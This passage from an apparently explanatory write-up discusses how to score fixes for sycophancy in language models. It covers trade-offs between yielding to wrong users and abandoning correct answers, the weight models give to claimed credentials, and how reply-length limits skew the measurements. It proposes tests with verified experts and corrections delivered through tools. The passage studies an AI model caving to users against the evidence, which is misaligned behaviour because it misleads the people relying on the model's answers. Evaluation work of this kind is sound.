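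The stubborn fix is better if the model was initially right more than about 92% of the time, because users then have few mistakes to correct. It is also better in the 80% example if abandoning a correct answer is more than about three times as harmful as keeping a wrong one. A developer should therefore publish all eight figures rather than a single score, since the relative harm of these two errors differs between a medical assistant and a trivia game.

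After the selective fix, the model still gives credentials some weight. When a user offers no evidence, a credential multiplies the odds that the model adopts the user's answer by about 1.8 if the user is wrong and 1.9 if the user is right. It is reasonable for these factors to be similar, because the model doesn't know which users are right. Judging whether they are too large would require grouping questions by the model's initial confidence. It is acceptable for the model to agree somewhat less often with correct users who offer no evidence, but not much less often with those who offer sound evidence.

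Reply length can also change the result. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its mistakes after an objection when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (short pieces of text), and 43% when the limit was 1,024. Yielding rose only from 8% to 14%. Short replies would therefore make a model look more stubborn than it is in normal use.

Two additions would make the scorecard a better test of how models treat real experts. The first would confirm the user's medical licence in the operator's instructions, to test whether the model gives a verified cardiologist more weight than someone who only claims to be one. The second would present the same correction through a reference work or a search tool, to test whether a fix meant to make the model defer less to users has also made it ignore its sources. With 1,000 conversations in each condition, the margin of error would be about 1.4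 percentage points for rates near 5% and 3 points for rates near 50%, small enough to detect the losses that Fein and colleagues found.
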